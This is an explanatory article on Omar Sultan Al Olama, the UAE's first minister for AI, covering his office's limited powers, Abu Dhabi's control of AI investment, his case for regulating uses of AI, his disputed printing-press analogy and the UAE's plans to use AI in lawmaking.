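# Omar Sultan Al Olama, the UAE's first AI minister, and his public positions on AI

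## The 2017 appointment and what the office can do

Omar Sultan Al Olama is the United Arab Emirates' Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications. He took on the AI portfolio in October 2017, aged 27, and became the world's first minister for AI. Since then he has spoken for the UAE, at home and abroad, on how governments should regulate AI, what it will do to jobs and how dangerous it might become. The UAE has put very large sums into AI, and how much of that effort he directs depends partly on how the country divides power.

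### A minister of state in a federation

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each under a hereditary ruler. The seven rulers sit on the Federal Supreme Council, which ratifies federal laws and elects a president from among its members. Substantive decisions need five of the seven votes, and MEED, a business publication on the Middle East, notes that the five must include Abu Dhabi and Dubai. In practice, according to the Forum of Federations' *Federal Countries*, the ruler of Abu Dhabi is always president and the ruler of Dubai always prime minister. The parliament, called the Federal National Council, has 40 members. It can examine draft laws and question ministers, according to the UAE Embassy's *Political System & Governance*, but its role is advisory.

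The cabinet drafts federal laws and the budget, and issues the regulations that put laws into effect. It deliberates in secret and decides by majority, and the prime minister's side wins a tie, according to the UAE government's *The UAE Cabinet*. Ministers are responsible to the president and the Supreme Council. A minister of state is a cabinet member with a defined portfolio, usually without a full ministry to run, and the government's cabinet list includes more than a dozen. Al Olama received a title, a cabinet seat and a small office, so press reports of a "ministry of AI" were imprecise.

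The UAE government announced a national AI strategy on 16 October 2017. The Jerusalem Post's *Minister for AI appointed in the UAE* reports that three days later Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, used Twitter to announce Al Olama's appointment as part of a new cabinet of 31 ministers. GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence* opens with Sheikh Mohammed's aim for the UAE to become the "world's most prepared country" for AI. In the same announcement, he created a portfolio for advanced skills and predicted that technology would make half of existing jobs redundant within ten years.

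Before his appointment, Al Olama was deputy director of future development in the Prime Minister's Office and managing director of the World Government Summit, the government's yearly conference in Dubai for officials and executives. Sheikh Mohammed, the prime minister, said he chose Al Olama because he had led the latest summit and the AI strategy, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Prime Minister Announces Cabinet Reshuffle*. Al Olama was an organiser and planner rather than a scientist, and the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama* lists his degree as business administration.

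### What the strategy asked for

The October 2017 strategy was short on detail. The UAE government's *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* lists its aims as improving government performance, making the UAE first in AI investment and creating a new market of high economic value. The government calls the strategy the first of its kind in the world, but Global Finance credits Canada, which also published a national AI strategy in 2017, with the first.

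A fuller document followed, the UAE government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*. Gulf News reported that the cabinet approved it separately. The text refers to the 2019 World Government Summit as a future event, so officials must have written most of it in 2018. In the foreword, which he signed, Al Olama writes that any new minister's task is to "orchestrate the vision set by the leadership", and he describes his own remit as "without pre-existing boundaries and constraints". He says the "UAE will build an AI economy, not wait for one", and argues that being the most prepared country means more than passing laws in response to change.

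Eight objectives follow. The first is to build a reputation as a destination for AI, with a brand called UAI and a seal of approval for safe and ethical AI companies. The middle ones cover adoption in industry and government, training, research and data, and the eighth covers governance and regulation.

The strategy's most quoted figure is AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) of extra output, a gain of 26%. It assumes that every industry automates everything it could with the technology of the day. That makes it an upper limit, but it has since been repeated as a forecast. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper by four US scholars for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives it as the amount AI is projected to add by 2031. The strategy's numbers on work have had less attention. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that about 43% of existing work activities in the UAE could be automated,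 and automation might affect almost 300,000 administrative and government jobs, some 125,000 of them held by Emirati citizens. Around 70% of employed Emiratis work for the state. Automating public services therefore means changing Emirati citizens' jobs first, which helps to explain why so much of the plan is about training.

The UAE government said Al Olama's office would broker partnerships, help other ministries use AI, run courses and pay for some pilots. The office funded research on an algorithm that detects tuberculosis in X-rays. More than 5,000 residents attended an AI summer camp in 2018, and the office set out to train every senior official. The government gave oversight of the strategy to the UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, which Al Olama chairs and which has members from all seven emirates. The council was also to review data management, ethics, cybersecurity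 and "global risks from AI". Abroad, the office was working with France towards an intergovernmental panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. The minister's remit had no set boundaries, but he had few means of acting on it, and the strategy does not give him power to license an AI system or to fine anyone.

### A wider title and a closer seat

In July 2020, during the pandemic, Sheikh Mohammed reorganised the government and added the digital economy and remote work to Al Olama's post. His reason, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces new UAE Government structure*, was that work in medicine, education and trade would change dramatically. The same reshuffle gave related portfolios to other ministers. Sultan Al Jaber took charge of a new, full Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology, and two other ministers of state received advanced technology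 and "government development and the future".

Al Olama's appointment in February 2023 probably mattered more. Sheikh Mohammed made him Director-General of the Prime Minister's Office while keeping him in charge of AI, the Dubai Media Office announced. The Prime Minister's Office advises the prime minister and the cabinet on decisions. The World Economic Forum's *Omar Sultan Al Olama* lists a second post from the same year, Director General of the office of Dubai's crown prince. There is little public record of this kind of influence, so it is hard to tell how much AI policy he has shaped through it. He had no federal agency of his own to lead until June 2026.

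Nearly all his other positions are federal or in Dubai. He chairs the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy and is deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation. His official biography lists only one Abu Dhabi institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, where he sits on the advisory board.

### What Abu Dhabi controls

That gap matters because the money, chips and laboratories are mostly in Abu Dhabi. The best-known company is G42, founded there in 2018. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, who according to CSIS also heads a sovereign wealth empire reportedly worth $1.5 trillion. *Beyond Techwashing* (Al Khatib, 2024), a critical essay for the AI Now Institute, says G42 operates as "an arm of the state".

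In January 2024 the president, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, set up the emirate's own Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council to make policy on research, infrastructure and investment. The Abu Dhabi Media Office listed Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, among the members. Al Olama was not on that list or on the enlarged 2025 list reported by Hit 96.7, a UAE radio station. According to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi forms AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2024), the council arguably moved technology policy closer to the ruler. The UAE Embassy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that within two months the council had created MGX, an investment company with G42 and the state fund Mubadala as founding partners. CSIS reports that MGX expects to reach $100 billion in assets.

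The Technology Innovation Institute, which builds the Falcon family of language models, belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body. Neither answers to the federal AI minister.

Even at the federal level, Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister, holds a more senior role on AI than Al Olama. He chairs the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council as Ministerial Council*. The council is a standing cabinet committee that the prime minister renamed in April 2026.

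In June 2024, for example, Al Olama said there would be "complete alignment" between the UAE and the United States on AI, but he had no means of carrying out that assurance himself. The costly part fell to G42, which by its own account had sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms and scrapped at least $1.7 billion worth of Chinese hardware. The CSIS paper questions how complete the break was, since the Chinese holdings reportedly moved to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund under Sheikh Tahnoon.

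### What he said the job was for, 2017 to 2022

The record of his statements, in this period and later, calls for some caution. He made many of them at events run by the UAE government, and UAE outlets reported them. *The National*, an English-language daily, belongs to International Media Investments, a company owned by Sheikh Mansour. *Al Bayan*, an Arabic daily, belongs to the Dubai government's media group. Al Khatib reports that *Al Roeya*, another daily owned by a company of Sheikh Mansour's, dismissed most of its staff in June 2022 after reporting on public displeasure at energy prices. There is little reason to think that such papers misquote ministers, but they seldom ask them hard questions, and a lack of criticism in the UAE is poor evidence that people there agree with him. The foreign interviews from these years are mostly friendly too.

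Al Olama began as an optimist about AI risk. Hours after taking the oath, he told a panel in Abu Dhabi that AI was "very narrow" in what it could do and that he did not expect the world to "see the negative any time soon". The threat to humanity that Stephen Hawking had warned of was "still a long time away", The National reported. *How the UAE's New Minister of AI Views the Future Of Tech* (Johnson, 2018), an interview for *Entrepreneur* four months later, lists among his duties identifying the indicators that governments should watch to avert potentially catastrophic outcomes. The speakers he expected at that month's summit included Nick Bostrom and Jaan Tallinn, both known for their concern that AI could end human civilisation. So he knew the argument but thought it was premature. In an interview carried by Retail Banker International after the 2020 reshuffle, he still held that "many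 roadblocks" stood in the way of superintelligence, and that pollution from data centres and the exclusion of women and people of colour from the industry deserved attention first.

Sheikh Tahnoon seems to have reached a different view. A foreign official told CSIS that by late 2024 Sheikh Tahnoon believed AI would soon be able to do any job at a human level. This account is second-hand, and he has said nothing similar in public.

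Al Olama told Al-Monitor (2019) that "We need to take the lead", and his case for moving early rested on the UAE's small population. He told Johnson that nations used to rise on talent and resources, and that a populous nation could always produce more talent. Population would matter much less, he argued, if a single AI system could outthink "a thousand Nobel laureates". This is a serious strategic argument for a small, rich state, though it assumes the very powerful AI that he was calling distant.

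He also said in Oxford Business Group's *Omar Al Olama, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence* that the Arab world had banned the printing press for 200 years and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Historians dispute whether there was ever a general ban, but the story explains why he treats refusing a technology as the greater danger. In the same interview, he forecast that within five to ten years AI would do all radiology and pathology without doctors.

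His approach to rules was already visible in the Regulations Lab, a federal scheme he described to Oxford Business Group. Companies try out a technology under temporary permission, and officials decide after six months whether to write it into law or start again. This is an early form of agile governance, in which governments move in small steps, run trials first and revise later. He also told Retail Banker International that one reason to set up in the UAE was that a firm that needed a regulation changed could get a hearing from senior officials. He was more guarded about jobs. He said some governments and companies replace workers with AI because it brings "quick wins", and that the UAE would choose uses that did the most for people's livelihoods and eliminated the fewest jobs, but he did not say how anyone would measure these effects.

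### Foresight or branding

The first reactions abroad were partly amused. The New Arab's *Virtual reality* (2017) reported that a "mammoth government" was adding three more ministries, and grouped their "unorthodox" names with those of the earlier ministries for happiness and tolerance. Nearly nine years later, some saw the decision as far-sighted. Yousef Al Otaiba, who as the UAE's ambassador in Washington is not a neutral judge, said in Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026), "Our leaders didn't wait for AI to arrive before preparing for it."

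Few dispute that the post was branding, but there is disagreement about what else it was. Reputation is the first objective of the government's own strategy, and Al Olama himself said in 2020 that his position "proves to the world" how firmly the leadership believes in AI. The CSIS scholars, who arranged some of their meetings through the UAE embassy, concluded that AI is a "genuine national priority" and that few governments are as serious about it. Their evidence is Abu Dhabi's investment, which is much better evidence that the country is serious than that the minister is important. Al Khatib does not doubt the money or the intent, and argues that the policy serves state security and geopolitical standing. Al Khatib pays so little attention to the AI minister that the essay attributes Al Olama's foreword to Sheikh Mohammed, the prime minister, and gives Sheikh Mohammed Al Olama's title.

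Other governments have since copied the title. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon, a former television host, as minister of AI and digital innovation on 13 May 2025, and GovInsider's *Canada appoints first AI minister* cited the UAE as the precedent. Adegboyega Ojo, who holds a research chair in AI governance at Carleton University, called the Canadian post "a positive and important first step" in Global Finance. That October Solomon signed an agreement on AI in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's signatory was Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi, its investment minister and the head of the Abu Dhabi state holding company ADQ, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes successful visit to the Gulf to strengthen trade ties* (2025).

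## 2023 and 2024: regulating the uses of AI, not AI itself

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year governments around the world were debating how to regulate AI. Al Olama had taken up his post before most of them began considering the question. In September 2023 TIME magazine included him in its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME listed him among the "shapers", according to The National's *Omar Al Olama named on Time list of 100 most influential people* (2023).

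In TIME's *Omar Al Olama*, the interview that went with the listing, he said he no longer thought the UAE could manage AI on its own. He was now "100% certain" that nobody could govern it "on an island", and he wanted a global treaty and a body like the UN to keep track of what the most advanced systems could do. Meanwhile, he thought it healthy that the EU, China and the United States were trying different rules, since no one would get them right the first time. He said the UAE would let companies try things out quickly under supervision and pass on what it learned, rather than compete with the big powers.

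### "You can't govern AI"

At a conference on generative AI in Dubai on 11 October 2023, Al Olama said, "You can't govern AI. It is impossible," and that anyone who claimed to be able to was "out of their minds", as Cabral reports in *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*. His reason was that AI is many tools, and a self-driving car needs different rules from a large language model. The Dubai Future Foundation, which organised the conference, quotes the other half of his claim, that "we can govern the use cases". That November he told Al-Monitor that regulating everything with "AI" in its name was trying to "boil the ocean".

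This is use-based regulation, which means setting rules for what AI does in a given field, such as driving or medicine, instead of passing one law for all AI. Al Olama gave more detail in *His Excellency Omar Sultan Al Olama*, an episode of Tools and Weapons, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He said there was no "silver bullet" and that governments had to analyse each use, the people it affected, and whether the user was a public body, a business or a university. He wanted universities to go furthest with AI, so that officials could see what was coming. He also described a senior official abroad who wanted to regulate language models but had never used one, which he likened to regulating cars without having been in one.

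Khalfan Belhoul, the Dubai Future Foundation's chief executive, took the same position at Davos in January 2024, saying that no one could govern AI "by the name" (The Stack, 2024).

### How the UAE made rules for self-driving cars

The self-driving car suits Al Olama's argument and is also a good example of agile governance. It went through the Regulations Lab, or RegLab, the trial scheme he had been promoting since before the pandemic. RegLab opened in January 2019 under a 2018 federal law. Officials and firms first work through a proposed use in workshops, and the cabinet approves each licence, according to the UAE Government's *Regulatory sandboxes in the UAE*. Electric cargo aircraft and a new kind of bond have also gone through RegLab.

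On 3 July 2023 the cabinet approved the first national licence for testing self-driving vehicles (Gulf News, *UAE Cabinet approves testing of self-driving vehicles on its roads*, 2023). It went to WeRide, a Chinese company whose robotaxis had already been on UAE roads for more than a year. Dubai had passed its own law that April (Nagraj, *UAE pushes ahead with autonomous vehicle adoption*, 2023). The emirate's transport authority licenses the vehicles under that law, and operators pay for all damage from accidents.

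The law firm Bracewell (2026) describes the more detailed rules for self-driving vehicles that Dubai adopted later, in November 2025. A manufacturer must certify that the vehicle has passed road trials elsewhere, and the vehicle must then pass further tests in Dubai's climate. It may drive only in designated lanes and zones. The operator must record its movements, faults and accidents, and may not alter those records without official approval. Abu Dhabi issued its first permits for fully driverless commercial vehicles that month, and officials there monitor the vehicles in real time.

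Rules like these are possible because a car has one use, so officials know where it will drive, who runs it and what sort of harm to test for. But Dubai took more than two and a half years to get from its law to the detailed rules. A federal traffic law of September 2024 gave the cabinet six months from the date it took effect to issue regulations, and Bracewell still listed them as pending in August 2026. Al Olama has criticised AI laws that take effect only "years down the line", and his own strongest example took about as long. However, the cars were on the road under permits in the meantime, so officials could learn from them.

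### The trouble with a general-purpose model

A language model is much harder to regulate by use. The same model can summarise a patient's notes, write a student's essay, advise a bank's customers and draft election messages, and each use would fall under a different authority. Every authority would need staff who understood the model, and would have to decide whether to blame a bad answer on the hospital or bank that used the model, or on the company that trained it.

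Al Olama recognized the staffing problem. He said in Fortune's *Insight from the UAE’s minister for A.I* (2023) that more than 400 officials had taken an eight-month AI course with the University of Oxford. He said on Smith's podcast that to graduate, they had to convince a panel that using AI in their own department would be responsible. But none of the examples the government lists for RegLab is a language model.

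The main objection to his view is that a general-purpose model gains its abilities, and some of its danger, in training, before anyone has chosen a use for it. Al Olama gave a good example himself when he told Smith that advances in biotechnology had cut the cost of creating a disease that could spread widely, from billions of dollars to less than $100,000, and that AI would fill in whatever an attacker did not know how to do. No ministry would license that use, and a health regulator that approved the model for clinics would have no particular reason to check whether it could help a terrorist create a disease.

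Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, said at Davos that AI models themselves must not make it easier to build something "illegal and terrible for the world", according to Arab News' *Debates rage at World Economic Forum over need to regulate AI* (2024).

A defender of Al Olama could reply that such attacks are already illegal, and that nobody can list in advance everything a model might be able to do. Both points are true, and the second makes testing models difficult and incomplete, but it doesn't follow that rules on uses are enough. A law can contain both kinds of rule. The EU's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, ranks uses by risk and also sets separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models. So one can accept everything Al Olama said about cars, and agree that different uses need different rules, but still reject his conclusion because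 the underlying model may need rules too.

### Warnings of catastrophe

In the same October speech, Al Olama warned of a "big catastrophe" if governments did not deal with AI's risks in time, and said that waiting 20 years to govern AI would be too late. He also said that AI-powered drones could work well in military operations, but "if this goes wrong, it's a big issue". These warnings were a change from 2017, when he called AI "very narrow" and expected no harm from it soon.

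He went further in *I Was the First AI Minister in History* (2024), published in TIME that January. Governments had tightened nuclear safety guidelines after Chernobyl and standardised the language of air traffic control after two jumbo jets collided in Tenerife. He argued that they could not risk waiting for an AI disaster, such as rogue AI paralysing critical infrastructure or cyberattacks killing large numbers of people.

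In October 2024 he made the point again, using social media as an example. He said it was already a problem in 2007 or 2008, but governments were only now discussing solutions, after seeing its effects on politics and mental health. With AI, he said, there was no time to wait for things to go wrong (Alomar, *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*).

Al Olama's claims in one speech that governing AI is impossible and that it is urgent are consistent if he meant that he opposed a single law for everything called AI and wanted many specific rules soon. The harms he chose are a bigger problem for his position. Rules for cars or clinics would not cover a rogue system, a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic, because these are not failures of a licensed service. His comparison with social media is also awkward, because the platforms were general products and much of the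 damage he described came from how they worked across all their users at once. If anything, that is a reason to examine the product early.

His own proposals also went against the October slogan, because they would govern AI itself. In the TIME article he asked governments to agree on "universal basic laws for AI", as simple as Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The first of Asimov's laws forbids a robot to harm a human or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Al Olama imagined an AI that had two critically ill patients and could treat only one. Under such a law, he wrote, it would leave the choice to a human. Both he and Altman had also recommended an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to The Circuit's *Sam Altman* (2024).

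Together, his statements describe two layers of regulation, with national rules for each use of AI and a short global agreement that binds every system. This position is easier to defend than "You can't govern AI". The article leaves out who would test a system against the basic laws and what would happen to a company whose system failed.

### The printing press

At the Fortune Global Forum in Abu Dhabi on 28 November 2023, Al Olama warned against overregulating AI. The Middle East had once led the world, he said, and fell behind because it "overregulated" the printing press. He had told a shorter version of this story before, but this time he gave the sultan's reasons and matched each with a present-day worry about AI. In his account, calligraphers feared for their jobs, and religious scholars feared fake copies of the Quran, which he compared to misinformation. The sultan's advisers did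 not know what the technology would do and preferred to let other societies try it first.

*World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) dates the printing ban to 1515, under Selim I. Al Olama said it lasted 189 years, but the first officially approved Ottoman Turkish press dates from 1727, 212 years after 1515. He was more careful on Smith's podcast, where he said that politics, climate and society had also contributed to the region's decline and called the ban the "nail in the coffin".

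The evidence for any such ban is poor. The historian Kathryn Schwartz examined it in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017). The literature mentioned four bans, but Schwartz found only two sultans' decrees on printing, and neither prohibited it, as Blair (2023) explains in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*. The 1727 decree authorised İbrahim Müteferrika to print books in Istanbul. The 1588 decree let two Italian merchants import books printed in Arabic, Ottoman and Persian and protected them from interference by officials, according to Leber (2025) in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*.

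Schwartz traced the story of the ban to André Thevet, a French traveller who knew no Arabic. Thevet wrote in 1584 that two sultans had forbidden printed books on pain of death, but he offered no evidence. The date of 1515 first appeared in the late 18th century, when an official at the French royal library cited a manuscript that nobody has identified. A hundred years earlier, Luigi Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner and spoke their language, had denied that there was a ban. A decree might have existed and been lost, but if there is no good evidence for the ban, there is also none for the sultan's three reasons.

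The Ottomans did wait almost three centuries to sanction printing in Ottoman Turkish. But *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) points out that they adopted new military technology quickly, which does not suggest a general fear of the unknown. Permitting printing also changed little at first. Ayalon argues in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that the history of printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the 19th century. This is a problem for the analogy, because if few people wanted printed books, lighter regulation would not have helped much.

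According to Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, the legal opinion behind Müteferrika's press did exclude books on Islamic law and theology, but it also appointed three religious scholars to check the texts. Scholars and calligraphers later did essential work for the state's Imperial Press. Başaran finds that tensions arose mostly because local people wanted a larger role in the press. Al Olama can still argue that a society may suffer greatly if it adopts an important technology late, but the Ottoman case does not show that regulation was to blame.

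Ali Ekber Cinar, a doctoral candidate in law, studied how England regulated the press up to the early 1700s and concluded that preventing monopoly and censorship depended on involving diverse voices, according to McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us* (2025). That lesson would be harder to apply in the UAE, where parliament only advises.

In April 2025 Al Olama added a British example when he cautioned against over-regulating AI. Abbas (2025) reports in *Minister cautions against over-regulating AI industry* that he recalled what Britain had done to its car industry in the 1800s. He presumably meant the Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The Act is better documented than the Ottoman ban, but it is an odd choice for him because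 it regulated a use of technology, the approach he favors for AI. Parliament wrote the rules for heavy steam engines and did not relax them for lighter vehicles until 1896. The example supports revising rules often, but it also shows that rules for a single use can stifle a technology.

### "Reskill, retool, retire"

At the same forum in Abu Dhabi, Al Olama described how the UAE would help workers affected by AI. Those whose jobs it disrupts would train for other work, those who keep their jobs would get the tools to do more with AI, and those too old to retrain could retire early. He called these the "three Rs" and said they were good because people would "feel like they have a choice".

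This goes further than his remarks in 2020, when he said only that the UAE would choose uses of AI that eliminate few jobs. It is plausible for Emirati citizens, most of whom work for the state, because the state can retrain its own staff or pension them off. But foreigners do most of the work in the UAE, and Hetzner's account of the plan covers neither them nor its cost. The Ottoman calligraphers are decent evidence for the second R. According to Başaran, they applied their skills to printing and helped make printed books attractive to readers used to manuscripts.

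### Davos and the Dubai summit

Al Olama made these arguments at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. On a panel with Smith and the UN's technology envoy, he said countries could not regulate AI in silos and that some were approaching it "with ignorance", according to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*. The UAE state news agency's report, carried by Aletihad, devotes more space to his call to "change the negative perception" of AI. His TIME article, which called the potential for harm "colossal", came out the day after the panel.

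He would probably see no conflict. In Abu Dhabi he had rated his own optimism at five out of ten, and said people should worry about any official who answered six or more, or four or less. The rating shows how he thought an official should sound, but not how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

The next month, as a host of the World Governments Summit in Dubai, he interviewed two of the industry's most powerful figures. On 12 February Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told him that there was no room for fear of AI and that every country should have its own "sovereign" AI. Nvidia sells the chips that such systems need. Asked about regulation, Huang compared AI to cars and medicines, according to the World Governments Summit's *Omar Al Olama interviews founder of NVIDIA* (2024). This is close to Al Olama's own view, though the comparison with medicines could also support testing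 AI before it is sold, because regulators require such tests for new drugs.

Altman appeared by video the next day and said the UAE could be the world's "regulatory sandbox", a contained place to test AI and see what went wrong, and could later lead the discussion of global rules. He had reasons to praise the country, since he was looking for Middle Eastern investors in a semiconductor venture and OpenAI already had a partnership with G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company (Newman, 2024, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*).

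Altman also asked what audits and safety measures the most powerful systems should face. Fast Company Middle East reported that he worried less about killer robots than about "very subtle societal misalignments", in which things go badly wrong without anyone intending harm. A nationwide trial might reveal some of these, and it would be a far bigger experiment than any trial under a RegLab licence. But a language model on trial in Dubai could be on sale everywhere else at the same time, whereas WeRide's cars stay on the roads where the UAE allows them.

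## 2025 to February 2026: faster adoption, and access to open models

On 21 April 2025 Al Olama opened the Dubai AI Retreat, a meeting of officials and technology executives at the city's Museum of the Future. He said that people everywhere discussed AI in terms of innovation and regulation, but the UAE had adopted a third idea, acceleration, as its "ethos". Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week* also quotes him as saying that "we should not compromise regulation for the sake of innovation". But his proposals that day were about getting people to use AI, whereas in January 2024 he had been asking governments to agree on basic laws that would bind every system.

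### What he proposed, and what followed

Al Olama said the UAE would rate every government department on how well it used AI, according to *UAE to evaluate government departments on AI use, minister says* (Alomar, 2025). The test would be whether life improved for residents, and departments were not to use AI for its own sake. This test is sensible but hard to apply, because a department can count the minutes it saves on a permit but can't easily tell how much that improves anyone's life.

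His model was the smart gates at Dubai's airports, where a camera recognises passengers' faces as they walk through. He called this "AI that you don't feel". The gates are convenient, but people who do not notice a system are unlikely to ask what it records, and face recognition is as useful to the police as it is to travellers.

He also wanted new companies to be "AI-first", with AI at the core of the business from the start. Economy Middle East reports that he said this of every company launched in the country, while Gulf News' *Dubai: All companies need to embrace AI* reports that he said it of every company in "our digital economy", which presumably excludes non-digital businesses such as restaurants. It was an appeal rather than a legal requirement, and the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* lists no AI legislation on the way.

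During the same week, Dubai announced an AI policy for government bodies, launched an AI academy and awarded its first AI Seals to companies, according to the organisers' summary, Dubai AI Week (2025). Al Olama later said that every federal and local government body had a chief AI officer, explaining, "I can't oversee every department myself."

The AI Seal is the clearest example of acceleration in practice. The national strategy had promised a seal of approval for safe and ethical AI companies. The scheme Al Olama described at Expand North Star, a start-up event in Dubai, grades companies from D to S, largely by how much they do in the UAE. According to Frontier Enterprise's *AI as national policy*, an ordinary AI company gets a D, one with representation in the country gets a C, and one that does research there would probably get a B. Companies that have their headquarters in the UAE or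 meet other criteria get an S. Only companies with a seal are eligible for government contracts, and if an S company and a C company make similar pitches, the agency must choose the S company.

The seal has become mostly a tool of industrial policy. A hospital can learn little from a high grade about whether a product is safe, and a local company could beat a foreign one whose system had gone through better tests. Companies do have to show how their models work, which protects officials from sellers who have no real AI.

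### From GITEX to the World Governments Summit

Over the next ten months Al Olama argued for adoption at a series of conferences. In October 2025 he said at GITEX, Dubai's technology fair, that no strategy would produce growth without talent. *Build bridges, not walls* (2025), a report by the technology outlet e27, adds that he pointed to the UAE's long-term visas and to funded degrees at its AI university. Entrepreneurs could already have a proposed trademark checked against the national database in about 20 seconds. He said that planners had to account for AI's energy demand, and warned that videos in which he seemed to promote investments were deepfakes. His first response to deepfakes was to call for better detection and identity checks rather than a new rule.

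At the Abu Dhabi Global AI Summit on 2 November, Al Olama said that AI should improve people's quality of life, and that productivity would follow as a "by-product". He had already put quality of life ahead of productivity in Axios' *UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers* (2023). This time he was more open about the motive, saying that the UAE wanted people to "stay and spend money, build families" (Badam, *Goal of AI should be to improve quality of life*). Foreign workers can leave, so pleasant public services are partly a way to keep them. This helps explain why he so often judges AI by airport gates and traffic lights.

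In December, at the BRIDGE Summit, a media conference in Abu Dhabi, he said more bluntly that companies that use technology well would absorb those that don't, and gave Netflix's deal to buy Warner Brothers as an example. Netflix overtook older companies by moving to streaming early, but it had to pick the right technology first. Al Olama had made a similar point at a World Economic Forum session in New York in September 2024, saying that governments must work out which uses of AI make economic sense and where the technology is not ready. He also complained there about "fearmongers" who talked of AI taking over the world, and said AI was still far from being able to do so.

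Al Olama told Euronews around the World Governments Summit in February 2026, "We want to deploy AI the fastest." *UAE harnesses AI to slash bureaucracy and speed up public services* (Gregory, 2026) also quotes him offering the country as a place where companies from "east, west, north, and south" could try out their best tools, because the UAE "does not choose sides". This is hard to reconcile with the "complete alignment" with the United States that he had promised in June 2024, or with G42's sale of its Chinese holdings. The UAE has much less freedom over whose chips it buys than over whom it invites to a summit.

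Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, told the same summit that 64% of working-age people in the UAE use AI, the highest rate in the world (Georgieva (2026), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Enhancing Countries' Preparedness*). Her source was a study by Microsoft, which has business in the UAE and co-hosted the November summit. The figure doesn't measure what people gain from using AI. Mohammed Bin Taliah, the government's chief of services, told Gregory that some services that used to take a working week now take less than ten minutes. The policy probably contributed to both, though a rich country where many people moved for work might have adopted AI quickly without it.

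Al Olama sounded less certain in a podcast interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, from around January 2026. He said AI would run invisibly through everything, like electricity, and people would hand many decisions over to machines. "I don't know if that's a positive thing," he said, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In an AI-Driven World, Al Olama Makes the Case for Cognitive Breadth*. He also said that broad knowledge would protect workers better than narrow expertise, but admitted this was speculation.

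### Using AI to write laws

By then his own government planned to use AI in some of its most important decisions. In April 2025, a week before the Dubai retreat, Sheikh Mohammed, the prime minister, had announced that the UAE would use AI to help write new laws and revise old ones. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70%.

Officials would build a database of federal and local laws and combine it with court judgments and data from public services. The AI would track how laws affected people and the economy, and would "regularly suggest updates", according to the Financial Times' *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025). Researchers told the newspaper that they knew of no comparable plan, and that other governments used AI for smaller jobs, such as summarising bills.

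A new Regulatory Intelligence Office runs the project. It belongs to the General Secretariat of the Cabinet, not to Al Olama's office. Sheikh Mohammed and the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, have made the public case for the project. At Davos in January 2026, Al Hammadi said the UAE had changed 90% of its laws in four years and that "AI can advise", with a human in command. She wanted a version other countries could use within two years, according to Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate* (2026).

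The secretariat published a white paper at Davos, written with the G42 company Presight and the consultancy PwC (UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026)). It describes a "digital twin" of UAE law, a live copy of the whole legal system that software can search. Officials could use it to find which existing laws a proposal would conflict with, get a first draft to review, and later check whether the new law had worked. One of the paper's principles puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*. That is a better aim than the 70% in the original announcement.

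The critics quoted in the Financial Times were mostly researchers in computing and digital government, not legal scholars. Vincent Straub of Oxford University said AI models hallucinate and are unreliable: "We can't trust them." He was talking about the models of early 2025, and his objection should weaken as models improve. Marina De Vos, a computer scientist at Bath University, worried that the AI might propose something that makes sense to a machine but not in a human society. Human reviewers should catch most such proposals, provided they have time to read them.

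Lawyers in the UAE have written more about safeguards and practical effects. Hashem Al Ahdal, of the law firm BSA, wants a mandatory human review before any draft goes forward for approval. Marie Chowdhry of Pinsent Masons expects rules to change more often. Frequent changes make it harder for people and companies to plan around a law.

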